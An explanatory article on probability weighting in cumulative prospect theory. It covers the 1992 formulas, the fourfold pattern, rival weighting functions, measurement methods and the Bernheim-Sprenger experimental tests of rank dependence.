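# Probability weighting in cumulative prospect theory: do people use numerical odds when they choose?

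## What does cumulative prospect theory say people do with odds?

Cumulative prospect theory is an account of how people choose between options whose outcomes depend on chance. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed it in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) from a simpler theory they had published in 1979. Economists have since applied it to insurance, gambling and the stock market. Its best-known claim is that people choose as if they replaced each probability with a different number, too high for rare outcomes and too low for likely ones.

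Each option is a prospect, or lottery, which is a list of possible outcomes with the probability of each. A ticket that pays $100 with a probability of 10%, and otherwise nothing, is a prospect, and so is $15 for sure. A prospect's expected value is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The ticket's expected value is $10, which is also what it would pay on average over many plays. But few people choose by expected value alone. Many would rather have $450,000 for certain than a 50% chance of $1 million.

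Expected utility theory, for decades the standard account of choice under risk, handles such cases by replacing money with utility, a number for how much a person wants an outcome. If the second half-million adds less utility than the first, the sure sum can be the better choice. The theory leaves the probabilities unchanged, multiplies each utility by its probability, and adds the results. An extra percentage point of probability is therefore worth the same anywhere on the scale, whether it raises a chance from 10% to 11% or from 99% to certainty.

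In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices that breaks this rule. The first is between a sure $1 million and a prospect with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the sure million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million exceed 0.10 times the utility of $5 million. The second requires the opposite, so no set of utilities satisfies both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), 17 of the 29 subjects in a 1974 experiment made this pair of choices.

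### Values and weights

*Prospect Theory: An Analysis of Decision under Risk* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) changed both of the numbers being multiplied, the value of each outcome and its probability. Outcomes count as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now, and a value function v turns each gain or loss into a number. The function flattens in both directions, so the step from $100 to $200 matters more than the step from $1,100 to $1,200. It is also steeper for losses than for gains. Tversky and Kahneman later found that the typical subject would accept an even chance of losing $100 only if the other outcome was a gain of about $200.

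The second change replaces each probability p with a number w(p), given by a probability weighting function. The function's shape, like the value function's, follows from what Tversky and Kahneman call diminishing sensitivity: a change matters less the further it is from a natural boundary. Probability has two such boundaries, impossibility and certainty, so raising a chance of winning from 0 to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, has more effect than raising it from 30% to 40%. The graph of w(p) therefore has an inverse-S shape. It rises steeply at first, lies above the diagonal for small probabilities, runs flat through the middle, and stays below the diagonal for large probabilities until it rises steeply again to 1.

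In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman gave both functions a formula, for which other researchers have since proposed alternatives. For gains, the value of x dollars is x^0.88, and the weighting function is

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

The exponents 0.88 and 0.61 are medians across subjects. If the 0.61 were 1, the curve would be the diagonal, and each probability's weight would equal the probability itself.

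For the ticket with a 10% chance of $100, the formula gives w(0.10) ≈ 0.186, nearly double the stated probability. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the person judges as good as the ticket. Here it is the sum c for which c^0.88 = 0.186 × 100^0.88, or about $15. This person would therefore be willing to pay more than the ticket's expected value of $10. With a 90% chance of $100, the weight is about 0.71 and the certainty equivalent is about $68, far below the expected value of $90. Almost all of that shortfall comes from the weighting. If the person used the plain probability of 0.90, the slight bend in the value function would lower the certainty equivalent only to about $89.

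### Why the weights became cumulative

With a single prize, the 1979 and 1992 theories work the same way. With several, the 1979 rule can favor a plainly worse option, because it transforms each probability separately. Suppose the ticket instead pays $100 with a probability of 5% and $99 with a probability of another 5%. This is a little worse than the original ticket. But w(0.05) is about 0.13, so the two weights total 0.26, well above the 0.186 given to the original 10%. A person who followed the rule exactly would prefer the worse ticket. Kahneman and Tversky avoided this in 1979 by assuming that people discard plainly inferior options before evaluating the rest, an assumption that drew criticism. The rule also did not extend easily to prospects with many outcomes.

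The repair, which the economist John Quiggin had proposed in 1982 for a related theory, is to apply w to cumulative probabilities. One ranks the gains from best to worst. The decision weight of an outcome is then w of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w of the chance of doing strictly better:

weight of the best outcome = w(p₁)

weight of the second best = w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁)

and so on down to the worst. For losses the calculation starts from the other end, with the largest loss, and uses a weighting function of its own. In a prospect that holds only gains or only losses, the weights always add up to 1. In the split ticket, the $100 and the $99 now share the 0.186 between them, and the preference for the worse ticket disappears.

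Suppose a prospect offers a 5% chance of $100, a 10% chance of $50 and otherwise nothing. The $100 is the best outcome, so its weight is w(0.05), or about 0.132. The chance of winning at least $50 is 15%, and w(0.15) is about 0.227. The $50 therefore gets 0.227 − 0.132, or about 0.095. The remaining 0.773 goes to winning nothing, which has a stated probability of 85%.

A 10% chance of the only prize had a weight of 0.186. Here the same 10% has about half that weight, slightly less than its face value, because the chance of a better prize already covers the steep part of the curve. Under the cumulative theory, people therefore overweight unlikely outcomes at the extremes (the best gains and the worst losses), not all unlikely outcomes. This assumption, called rank dependence, makes the theory mathematically tidy, but experiments can also test whether people behave this way.

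The curve can also accommodate Allais's choices. The percentage point between 99% and certainty carries a weight of about 0.088, ten times the 0.009 of the point between 10% and 11%, so a 1% risk of getting nothing weighs heavily against giving up the sure million. But the weighting is not enough by itself. With these weights, a person makes both of Allais's choices only if $5 million is worth between about 1.05 and 1.47 times as much to them as $1 million. The 1992 value function makes it worth about four times as much, and so predicts that the typical subject would turn down the sure million. Tversky and Kahneman fitted that function to prizes of no more than $400, and it evidently does not hold for millions.

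### The fourfold pattern

The 1992 figures come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford without special training in decision theory. Each attended three one-hour sessions and received $25, whatever they chose. A computer showed a prospect, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, with a price list of seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the prospect and each amount. A second list, with amounts closer together, narrowed down the point at which the student switched. Tversky and Kahneman took the middle of the remaining gap as the certainty equivalent, so the students never had to name a price. Each student worked through 28 prospects with gains and 28 with losses.

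The table compares the median answers for four of these prospects with the amounts the fitted formulas give. The weighting exponent is 0.69 for losses, compared with 0.61 for gains.

| Prospect | Expected value | Median certainty equivalent | From the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
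| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 |

The students valued the long shot at almost three times its expected value, which is risk seeking, but they would have traded a 95% chance of $100 for a sure $78, which is risk aversion. These attitudes reversed for losses. The median student would have paid $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, more than the expected loss of $5, much as people do when they buy insurance. To avoid a 95% chance of the same loss, the student would have paid at most $84, less than the expected loss of $95. The fourfold pattern is this combination of risk seeking for unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk aversion for likely gains and unlikely losses.

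The weighting function accounts for all four cases. In the theory, people overweight a 5% chance, which makes a small chance of winning more attractive and a small chance of losing more frightening. They underweight a 95% chance, which makes a likely gain less attractive and a likely loss less frightening. Expected utility theory has difficulty here because a utility function curved to explain why people buy insurance will not explain why they buy lottery tickets.

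Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern, and all 25 were mostly risk averse for likely gains and risk seeking for likely losses. Individual answers were noisy, though: when students valued the same prospect again in another session, the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.55 on average. No real money depended on their choices, but Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing that used real payoffs. Master's students there could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session, and they still priced a 5% chance at three times its expected value on average. However, they showed little risk aversion when the chance of winning was moderate or high. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to the method, since the Beijing students had to state selling prices, and people tend to ask more for a prospect than their choices imply it is worth to them. If so, the risk-averse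 half of the pattern for gains can fade when people are asked in a different way.

The older evidence has held up well. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) reports on 4,098 people in 19 countries who answered the 1979 questions. The original result appeared for 94% of the questions, though the effects were often weaker. So people do make these choices, at least when an experimenter states the odds and asks for a decision.

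### Overweighting and overestimating

The weighting function describes how much the likelihood of an event counts in people's choices, not how likely they believe it to be. Barberis, in *The Psychology of Tail Events*, calls it a common misconception to read the function as a theory of misjudgment, in which people believe that a 10% chance is really 18.6%. In his account, a person first judges how likely an event is, and then decides how much that likelihood should count. Someone who takes a 5% risk for a 10% risk makes an error of belief in the first step, and may then weight the mistaken 10% at 0.186. Someone who knows that the risk is 5% may still give it a weight of 0.13. The subjects in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments were given the probabilities in writing, so Barberis holds that false beliefs cannot explain their choices.

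Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people overweight a small chance or overestimate it. For example, many people choose home insurance with a low deductible, the part of a claim that they must pay themselves. They may give too much weight to the small chance of having to claim, or they may believe that chance is larger than it is, and either could lead them to buy the same policy. Telling which is true would require good data on what buyers believe, and Barberis notes that such data are scarce. The difference matters for advice because better information should correct an overestimate, but someone who overweights a risk already has that information.

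### Three readings of the curve

Even when people know the odds and the curve fits their choices, it is unclear what the curve describes. The most modest answer is that it only summarises those choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction for expected utility theory, between the claim that people choose as if they had certain utilities and degrees of belief and the stronger claim that they choose as they do because they have them. On the modest reading, a weight of 0.186 for a 10% chance describes only how someone treats such chances when choosing, whether they do so by calculation, habit or a rule of thumb. The test of such a summary is whether a curve fitted to some of a person's choices predicts the others.

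Economists often go further and treat the curve as a taste. Barberis describes probability weighting as a feature of preferences, like preferring one good to another. A person with this taste understands that the chance is 10% but cares about it more than in proportion. This isn't a mistake, so the taste should survive reflection and rewording of the question. Allais believed that sensible people could stand by his pair of choices. At a symposium in Paris in 1952, he put them to Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms underpin modern expected utility theory, and Savage chose against his own axioms. On reflection, Savage changed his mind and called his original choices an error, comparable to holding contradictory beliefs. His reversal casts doubt on the idea that the preference was a taste, but he was one statistician with a theory to defend, so his case shows little about other people.

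On the boldest reading, the formula describes mental steps in which a person registers the probability, transforms it, and combines the result with the value of the outcome. Diminishing sensitivity sounds like a claim about such steps, and Tversky and Kahneman do divide a decision into framing the options and then valuing them. But they doubted that the formula would prove accurate in detail, suspected that the weights would shift with the wording of a prospect and with the number and spacing of its outcomes, and wrote that people fall back on shortcuts when a problem is complex. This reading needs the most evidence, because people can only transform a probability they have taken in. If they decide without taking in the odds, the reading is false for those decisions, even if the curve fits them.

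### Three ways to neglect the odds

Critics who say that people neglect probabilities may mean any of three things. One is that people don't seek the odds when they investigate a decision for themselves, but ask about other things. The 1992 experiment has no bearing on this claim, because the computer displayed every probability, along with the expected value. Someone who would never think to ask for a probability might still make good use of one when it is supplied. When none is supplied, the theory's weights must come from somewhere else, and the 1992 version allows weights that attach directly to events.

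Another claim is that people do not respond to the odds they have. In this strict form of probability neglect, a choice or valuation changes little or not at all when the probability changes. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study did respond to probability. Their median certainty equivalent for a chance at $100 rose from $14 to $78 as the chance rose from 5% to 95%. However, Tversky and Kahneman thought that people might either ignore a tiny probability or greatly overweight it.

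The remaining claim is that people respond unevenly to changes in probability, and it is the only claim the inverse-S curve expresses. When the chance of winning $100 rose from 25% to 50%, the students' median certainty equivalent rose by $11, or 44 cents per percentage point. It rose by $14 between 0% and 5%, or almost $3 per point, and by $22 between 95% and 100%.

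## What shape is the weighting function, and how is it measured?

The prices that Tversky and Kahneman's students put on a chance at $100 rose unevenly, but a price reflects how much people value money as well as how they treat odds. In a survey published in 1999, Richard Gonzalez and George Wu asked students about the odds alone. Most said that an improvement from 5% to 10% was more significant than one from 30% to 35%, and that 90% to 95% was more significant than 65% to 70%. These judgments fit the 1992 formula, in which the step from 5% to 10% adds 0.055 to the weight and the step from 30% to 35% adds 0.026. However, the students were judging how significant a change was, which is not the same as choosing.

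Wu and Gonzalez (1996), in *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function*, tested the bend with choices, using a method that works whatever the value function looks like. They built "ladders" of questions, each of which adds the same extra chance of the same prize to both options. Suppose the bottom rung is a choice between a 5% chance of $240 and a 7% chance of $200. On the next rung both options gain a further 10% chance of $200, then 20%, and so on. In expected utility theory the addition cancels out, so nobody should change sides. In the cumulative theory, if k is the added chance, the advantage of the option that offers only $200 is

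[w(0.07 + k) − w(0.05 + k)] × v(200) − w(0.05) × [v(240) − v(200)]

Only the first bracket changes from rung to rung. It is the weight added by raising a probability from 5% + k to 7% + k, so it measures how steep the curve is there. If more people choose the $240 option as k grows, the curve is flattening, and if fewer do, it is steepening. Wu and Gonzalez found that the curve flattens up to a probability of about 0.40 and steepens beyond that. They also found that it bends well away from 0 and 1, so its shape is not only a special reaction to impossibility and certainty. However, the calculation assumes rank dependence.

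### The formulas

Inverse-S curves vary from person to person in their sensitivity and elevation. Someone with low sensitivity gives similar weights to a 30% chance and a 60% chance, because the curve is nearly flat between them. Someone with high elevation gives more weight to every chance of winning, and so is more willing to gamble. The formulas differ mainly in whether they let sensitivity and elevation vary separately.

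Tversky and Kahneman's formula has one parameter, the exponent γ, which they estimated at 0.61 for gains. Lowering γ flattens the middle of the curve but also pulls it down. A 50% chance has a weight of 0.42 when γ is 0.61, and of 0.27 when γ is 0.40. The formula therefore cannot describe someone who hardly distinguishes between moderate chances but gives them all high weights. Nardon and Pianca (2015), in *Probability weighting functions*, also note that when γ is below about 0.28, the curve slopes downward over part of its range, which would make a better chance of winning less attractive. Most estimates of γ are well above that.

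The form called linear in log odds separates the two features. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), so a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. The formula is

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

or, after taking logarithms of the odds on both sides,

ln(w / (1 − w)) = γ × ln(p / (1 − p)) + ln δ

This is a straight line with slope γ and intercept ln δ. If both parameters are 1, weights equal probabilities. A γ below 1 pulls all odds toward even, which raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, and a δ above 1 raises the whole curve. At a probability of 50%, the log odds are zero, so the weight is δ / (1 + δ) for any γ. This line also follows from some theories of imprecise perception.

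Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, started instead from a regularity in choices. When the chances of winning two prizes shrink in the same proportion, the riskier option becomes relatively more attractive. Suppose a person finds $10,000 for sure as good as a 50% chance of $30,000. Expected utility theory then requires that a 50% chance of $10,000 be as good as a 25% chance of $30,000. Prelec's example is someone who needs only a one-in-six chance of $30,000 to find it as good as the 50% chance of $10,000.

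Prelec then assumed that such a pattern survives if the person has to win twice in a row, or any number of times, once the sums of money have been adjusted. Together with some more familiar conditions, this leads to

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1

The formula has this property because having to win N times in a row raises p to the power N, which multiplies −ln p by N. That multiplies (−ln p)^α by N^α for every probability, so two prospects that were equally good can be made equally good again by changing the prizes. The person with the coin and the die has an α of about 0.73.

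Every curve of this kind crosses the diagonal at 1/e, or about 0.37, because −ln(1/e) is 1 and 1 to any power is still 1. The slope at that point is α. As α approaches 1 the curve approaches the diagonal, and as it approaches 0 the curve goes flat everywhere except near the ends. The fixed crossing point saves a parameter, but it rules out anyone who underweights a 20% chance. Prelec's more general form adds a second parameter:

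w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

A β above 1 lowers the curve and a β below 1 raises it, while α still governs how strongly it bends.

Nardon and Pianca show that, with suitable parameters, this curve and the log-odds curve look almost identical. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, add that the two can be told apart only at extreme probabilities, which experiments seldom include. The choice of formula therefore matters most for very rare events, where there is the least evidence to guide it.

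### From answers to a curve

The most direct way to measure a weight is with a certainty equivalent. If a person judges c dollars as good as a chance p of winning x dollars, the theory implies that v(c) = w(p) × v(x), so the weight w(p) is v(c) / v(x). But the researcher has to know the value function v first. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study, the students' median certainty equivalents were $14 for a 5% chance of $100 and $78 for a 95% chance. If value is proportional to money, the two weights are 0.14 and 0.78. If value is money to the power 0.88, as Tversky and Kahneman estimated, they are 0.18 and 0.80. With a power of 0.44, they would be 0.42 and 0.90.

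All three combinations reproduce the students' answers exactly. For prospects with a single prize, raising the value function and the weighting function to the same power changes none of the predicted choices. Such data therefore cannot show how much of a choice comes from how people value money and how much from how they weight odds, however much of it is collected.

Prospects with two prizes can separate the weighting function from the value function, because the theory adds the two weighted values together. Replacing both 1992 functions with their square roots doesn't change the certainty equivalent of any single-prize prospect. But for a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, it raises the certainty equivalent from about $78 to about $96.

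Real answers are noisy, though, and the trade-off persists in practice. Stott (2006) recounts in *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie* that Gonzalez and Wu (1999) could explain the same risk taking with either a higher weighting curve and a more sharply bent value function, or a lower weighting curve and a straighter value function. In the earlier studies Stott collected, the value function's exponent for gains ranges from about 0.2 to 0.9. Combining a weighting parameter from one study with a value function from another is therefore unsafe.

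Many researchers use choices between two prospects instead of certainty equivalents. In eight experiments that Stott lists, people who faced the same pair of prospects twice changed their choice between 12% and 33% of the time. To allow for this inconsistency, researchers add a third component, a choice function, which turns the difference in value between two prospects into a probability of choosing one of them. The usual choice function, the logit, puts that probability near 50% when the prospects are nearly equal in value and near 0% or 100% when their values are far apart. A computer then searches for the parameters that make the person's actual choices most probable.

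### Measuring without a formula

A wrong formula can distort the result, so some researchers do without one. Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe's trade-off method, published in 1996, bases each question on the previous answer. Suppose one prospect offers an even chance of $100 or $20, and another an even chance of some larger sum or $10. The person names the larger sum that makes the two equally good, say $130. The researcher then replaces the $100 with $130 and asks again, and the person says, for example, $165. Both times, the increase in the larger prize offsets the same drop from $20 to $10, at the same odds. The steps from $100 to $130 and from $130 to $165 must therefore be equal in value to the person, whatever weight they give to an even chance.

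Once the researcher knows that $130 lies halfway in value between $100 and $165 for a person, the researcher can measure that person's probability weights. The person is asked what chance of getting $165, and otherwise $100, would be as good as $130 for sure. The chance they name has a weight of one half.

*The nature of heterogeneity in risk attitudes* (Richard, 2022) points out that an error in an early answer carries over into all the later ones, and that a person who sees how the questions are built may gain by misstating an answer. Another approach treats the value of each sum and the weight of each probability as a separate unknown. That works only if the experiment uses few different sums, and even then it can fit noise as if it were a pattern.

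Still, the formula-free methods give similar results. Stott's survey includes Mohammed Abdellaoui's measurements from 2000, which used an extension of the trade-off method. Summarizing them with the 1992 formula gives a γ of 0.60, almost the same as Tversky and Kahneman's 0.61. A similar study of medical decisions, by Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto, gives 0.67. The inverse-S shape therefore does not come from the choice of formula alone.

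### Stott's comparison of 256 versions

Fitting the theory requires a value function, a weighting function and a choice function at once, so Stott tested them in combination. Eight value functions, eight weighting functions and four choice functions gave 256 versions of the theory. Ninety-six people at the University of Warwick each made 90 choices between prospects with sums of up to £40,000. Each person played one of their choices for real, with the sums scaled down so that the top prize was £5. Stott fitted all 256 versions to each person's choices separately and ranked them by a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.

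The best version combined a power value function, Prelec's one-parameter curve and the logit, but six other versions did not do significantly worse. The popular combination of a power function, the log-odds curve and the logit did do worse, though not by much.

Prelec's two-parameter curve ranked above the one-parameter curve when Stott averaged over all the combinations, but that advantage came from pairings with poor value functions. When Stott removed the weak components, the one-parameter curve ranked higher. The second parameter had mostly been compensating for faults elsewhere in the model. However, earlier studies by Gonzalez and Wu and by Bleichrodt and Pinto rejected both one-parameter curves for individuals, so it is still unclear how many parameters a person's curve needs.

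Stott's estimates show how much the trade-off can matter. With the log-odds form, the median sensitivity was 0.96, which is almost no bend, and the median elevation was 1.40. The value function had a median exponent of 0.19, so £40,000 was worth only about 14% more than £20,000. It accounted for most of the caution that other studies attribute to the weights. Stott suggests the large sums, the payment scheme and the choice of questions as possible reasons. The questions also used no probabilities between 0 and 10% or between 90% and 100%, where an inverse-S curve departs most sharply from a straight line. Still, versions with unweighted probabilities ranked below average, which suggests that many individuals' curves did bend, though not all in the same direction.

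### How general is the shape?

The broadest evidence comes from Imai and colleagues, who combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering 52,000 subjects in 69 countries. They converted the various formulas to a common scale as far as possible and gave less weight to imprecise estimates. The average sensitivity is 0.68 (95% credible interval 0.66 to 0.70). The average elevation is 0.98 (0.95 to 1.02), which shows little sign of general optimism or pessimism.

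The table shows the weights implied by four sets of estimates for stated probabilities. Imai and colleagues' estimates combine gains and losses, and the others are medians for gains. Gonzalez and Wu's 1999 medians were 0.44 for sensitivity and 0.77 for elevation.

| Estimates | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Gonzalez and Wu | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
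| Stott | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Imai and colleagues | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

All four sets of estimates give a 10% chance more than its face value, though by different amounts.

The average curve is less bent than the one from 1992, and it is less clear where it crosses the diagonal. Prelec put the crossing at about one third. With an elevation of 1, the log-odds curve crosses at 0.50 but Prelec's crosses at 0.37. Imai and colleagues treat the two elevation scales as equivalent, so their average elevation cannot show where the average curve crosses.

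The bend is the most dependable finding. Imai and colleagues estimate a 99.2% probability that a new study of gains would find a sensitivity below 1. About 8% of the published estimates are above 1, but these tend to be imprecise, and all of them fall below 1 after the statistical adjustment. The strength of the bend is much harder to predict. The recorded features of a study, including its country, subjects, type of reward and method, together explain only 21.5% of the variation in sensitivity and 20.9% in elevation. The method of elicitation is the best single predictor.

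The shape is found in many parts of the world. Two of the studies in the meta-analysis each covered 30 or more countries. Sensitivity is about 0.09 higher in North America than in Europe, and estimates for other continents do not differ clearly from Europe's. The earlier replication in 19 countries is consistent with this, although it repeated particular questions and did not fit a curve. But 60% of the estimates come from Europe and only 3% from Africa. Because 80% come from university populations, the evidence is stronger for students in many countries than for people in general.

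People's weighting curves differ a good deal. Richard reanalyzed choices by 139 students and employees at a university in Moldova, who had each faced 70 pairs of prospects. One in three could play out a choice for real, and those who did earned more than half an average week's salary. A model that gave everyone the same value function but separate weighting curves predicted choices as well as one in which both varied. Predictions became much worse when everyone had to share a weighting curve. Most of the differences were in the curves' elevation. Changes in elevation are also the easiest to offset with changes in the value function, so other data might split the variation between the two functions differently. Richard also warns that with so few choices per person, some apparent differences are noise.

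Mixture models assume that a population contains a few types of people, and estimate each type's behavior and its share of the population. Glenn Harrison and Elisabet Rutström used one in 2009 to divide people between expected utility theory and prospect theory. In 2010 Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper, working with Swiss and Chinese subjects, found that about a fifth weighted probabilities almost linearly and chose roughly by expected value. An average curve can therefore overstate the curvature for some people and understate it for most others.

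### What a good fit shows

A curve that fits well shows that choices vary with the stated odds in a regular way. The average sensitivity of 0.68 is far from zero, the value expected if people ignored the odds entirely. The fit cannot show whether people would have asked for the odds if they had not been given them.

A fitted weighting curve does not show that anyone transforms a probability into a weight. Suppose a person values half of all prospects at their expected value, and ignores the odds in the other half, treating them as even chances. On average, a 10% chance then counts as 30% and a 90% chance as 70%. A curve fitted to these choices would be too high at low probabilities, too low at high ones and flat in the middle, even though the person never distorted a probability.

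There is some evidence that attention plays a part. *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention* (2018) reports that people with more strongly curved weighting functions paid less attention to probabilities while choosing. Directing people's attention toward gains or losses in a second experiment changed how strongly losses counted in their choices. That experiment did not manipulate attention to probabilities, so it is unclear whether people underuse the odds because they look at them less, or look at them less because the odds matter less to them.

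## Does an outcome's weight depend on its rank?

Cumulative prospect theory assumes rank dependence, meaning that an outcome's weight depends on whether it is the best, a middling one or the worst. Most measurements of the weighting curve cannot test this assumption because they use prospects with a single prize. Tversky and Kahneman adopted the assumption in 1992 to fix a mathematical problem, so its place in the theory is not evidence that people weight outcomes this way.

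### The fault that ranks repair

As the split $100 ticket showed, a person who weights each probability separately, as the 1979 rule requires, may prefer a prospect that is plainly worse. Economists call such a choice a violation of stochastic dominance. One prospect dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum, and a better chance of reaching some. *A Defense of Prospect Theory in Bernheim & Sprenger's Experiment* (Abdellaoui, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example, a prospect with a 1% chance of each of 99 sums barely above $1 and a 1% chance of nothing. With a separate weight of about 0.055 for each 1% chance, the formulas give this prospect a value of $6.90, more than six times its largest prize.

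Kahneman and Tversky wrote their 1979 theory for prospects with at most two nonzero outcomes, so this example goes beyond its intended scope. But a theory of risk has to cover the stock market and most insurance policies, which involve many possible outcomes. Cumulative weights avoid the problem, and Quiggin showed in 1982 that, under mild assumptions, they are the only kind of probability weighting that does.

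### Bernheim and Sprenger's test

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, devised a test of rank dependence that requires no formula for the value function or the weighting function. Take a prospect with a 40% chance of $30, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18. Raise the $24 to $29, which makes the prospect better. Then lower the $18 until the person finds the new prospect exactly as good as the original. Bernheim and Sprenger call the amount taken off the $18 the equalizing reduction, k. If m is the $5 increase, then for small changes

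k / m ≈ (weight of the $24 / weight of the $18) × (v′(24) / v′(18))

where v′ is the steepness of the value function at each sum.

We then replace the $30, which both prospects share, with $23. The $24 and the $18 keep their probabilities, and the slope of the value function at each amount stays the same. The only difference is that the $24 has moved from second best to best. If k changes, the relative weights must have changed.

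Expected utility theory and separate weighting both predict no change. In the cumulative theory, the weight of the $24 rises from w(0.7) − w(0.4), about 0.16, to w(0.3), about 0.32, while the weight of the $18 stays at about 0.47. The theory therefore predicts that the person will accept a reduction about twice as large. In *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, Bernheim and Sprenger calculate that the 1992 parameters imply a reduction of $1.67 when the shared prize is $30 and $3.22 when it is $23.

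They ran the test with 153 people at Stanford, using price lists in which the $18 fell step by step. They used three sets of probabilities and six values of the shared prize, three above $29 and three between $18 and $24. They paid subjects according to one randomly chosen answer, and the average subject earned about $27. The table leaves out ten people who switched back and forth within a list.

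| Chances of the shared prize, $24 and $18 | Observed, $24 best | Observed, $24 second | 1992 formulas, $24 best | 1992 formulas, $24 second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | $9.02 | $9.28 | $5.17 | $3.88 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | $4.31 | $4.34 | $3.22 | $1.67 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | $2.63 | $2.56 | $2.39 | $1.39 |

When the $24 dropped from best to second best, the reductions changed by −3% to +3%, and none of the changes differed significantly from zero. The 1992 parameters predict falls of 29% to 66%. These percentages are differences in logarithms, which overstate large falls. The 66% fall, for example, is from $3.22 to $1.67, which is 48% in ordinary terms. The same subjects also valued single-prize prospects, and those answers gave a standard inverse-S curve with an exponent of 0.715, which predicts falls of 22% to 46%.

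A straight weighting function would also leave the reductions unchanged, because then w would be as steep between 0.4 and 0.7 as between 0 and 0.3. So Bernheim and Sprenger looked at how people's answers changed when the probabilities changed but the order of the prizes stayed fixed. Those answers imply that the curve is about 19% less steep between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. Under the cumulative theory, the curve would therefore have to be straight to explain the responses to rank, but bent over the same range to explain the responses to probability.

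Individual results matter because averages might hide opposite shifts in different people. The median individual's reduction did not change at all. Bernheim and Sprenger also used each person's curve to predict how much that person's reductions should shift, and the predictions had almost no correlation with the actual shifts.

Another possibility is that subjects simplified the task by ignoring the prize that both options shared, a shortcut called cancellation. Someone who ignores the $30 or the $23 cannot respond to its rank. To test this, Bernheim and Sprenger ran a further experiment with 84 people in which they raised one prize by $4 and lowered both of the others, so that the two options had no outcome in common. Cumulative prospect theory predicts that the reduction people will accept dips when the raised prize is the middle one. Instead, the reduction declined smoothly, and only 4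 of the 72 people with usable answers showed the predicted dip for both sets of probabilities.

Bernheim and Sprenger also tested the 1979 rule, which weights each probability separately. They asked people to value a prospect with a 40% chance of $30 and a 60% chance of $20, then split the 60% into a 30% chance of $20.50 and a 30% chance of $19.50. Under their version of the rule, the split should have raised the value sharply, but the average certainty equivalent fell by 47 cents. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people weight probabilities separately but also dislike prospects with more outcomes, because these are harder to understand.

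### The defense of rank dependence

Abdellaoui and colleagues, who include Peter Wakker and George Wu, reply that the experiment measured shortcuts rather than preferences. The price lists contained 980 questions, most of them about nearly identical prospects, and the shared prize was always in the leftmost column, where subjects could easily skip it. Subjects also had little reason to answer carefully, since the options differed by a few dollars that they might never receive. Using small differences has an advantage, because the value function is almost straight over a short range, but the philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1931 that people may not bother about them.

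Cancellation is a plausible explanation for the main experiment. The subjects clearly attended to the odds, because their reductions fell by half when the chance of the shared prize dropped from 60% to 40% and the chance of $18 rose from 10% to 30%. But someone who compared only the $24 and the $18, with their probabilities, would answer the same way. Cancellation cannot explain the experiment that had no shared prize. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that people in that experiment may have reduced the problem to a gain of $4 against a loss of k "otherwise", in which case ranks would again play no role.

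They also point to earlier studies that took more care to prevent shortcuts. Elke Weber and Britt Kirsner found rank dependence in 1997 when they asked people to price prospects rather than choose between them. Enrico Diecidue, Wakker and Marcel Zeelenberg used larger differences, visual aids and filler questions in 2007, and found that weights changed with rank. However, some weights also changed when the ranks did not, which the theory does not allow. The events in that study also had no stated probabilities.

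A different objection is that Bernheim and Sprenger's main experiment moved an outcome only between the middle and the top. Abdellaoui and colleagues say rank dependence is often weak or even reversed there, and they expect a stronger effect between the middle and the bottom. But accepting this defense means giving up part of the standard account, because the 1992 parameters predict a large effect at the top, and the theory explains the appeal of long shots by putting extra weight on the best outcome.

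Abdellaoui and colleagues add that Bernheim and Sprenger misstated the 1979 rule. The rule counts the smallest gain in full, since the person is sure to get at least that much, and weights only the amounts above it. Correctly stated, it predicts that splitting the $20 should barely change a prospect's value, but that splitting a 60% chance of $30 should still raise it noticeably. In the experiment, splitting the $30 chance lowered the value. So the correction removes only part of the evidence against the 1979 rule.

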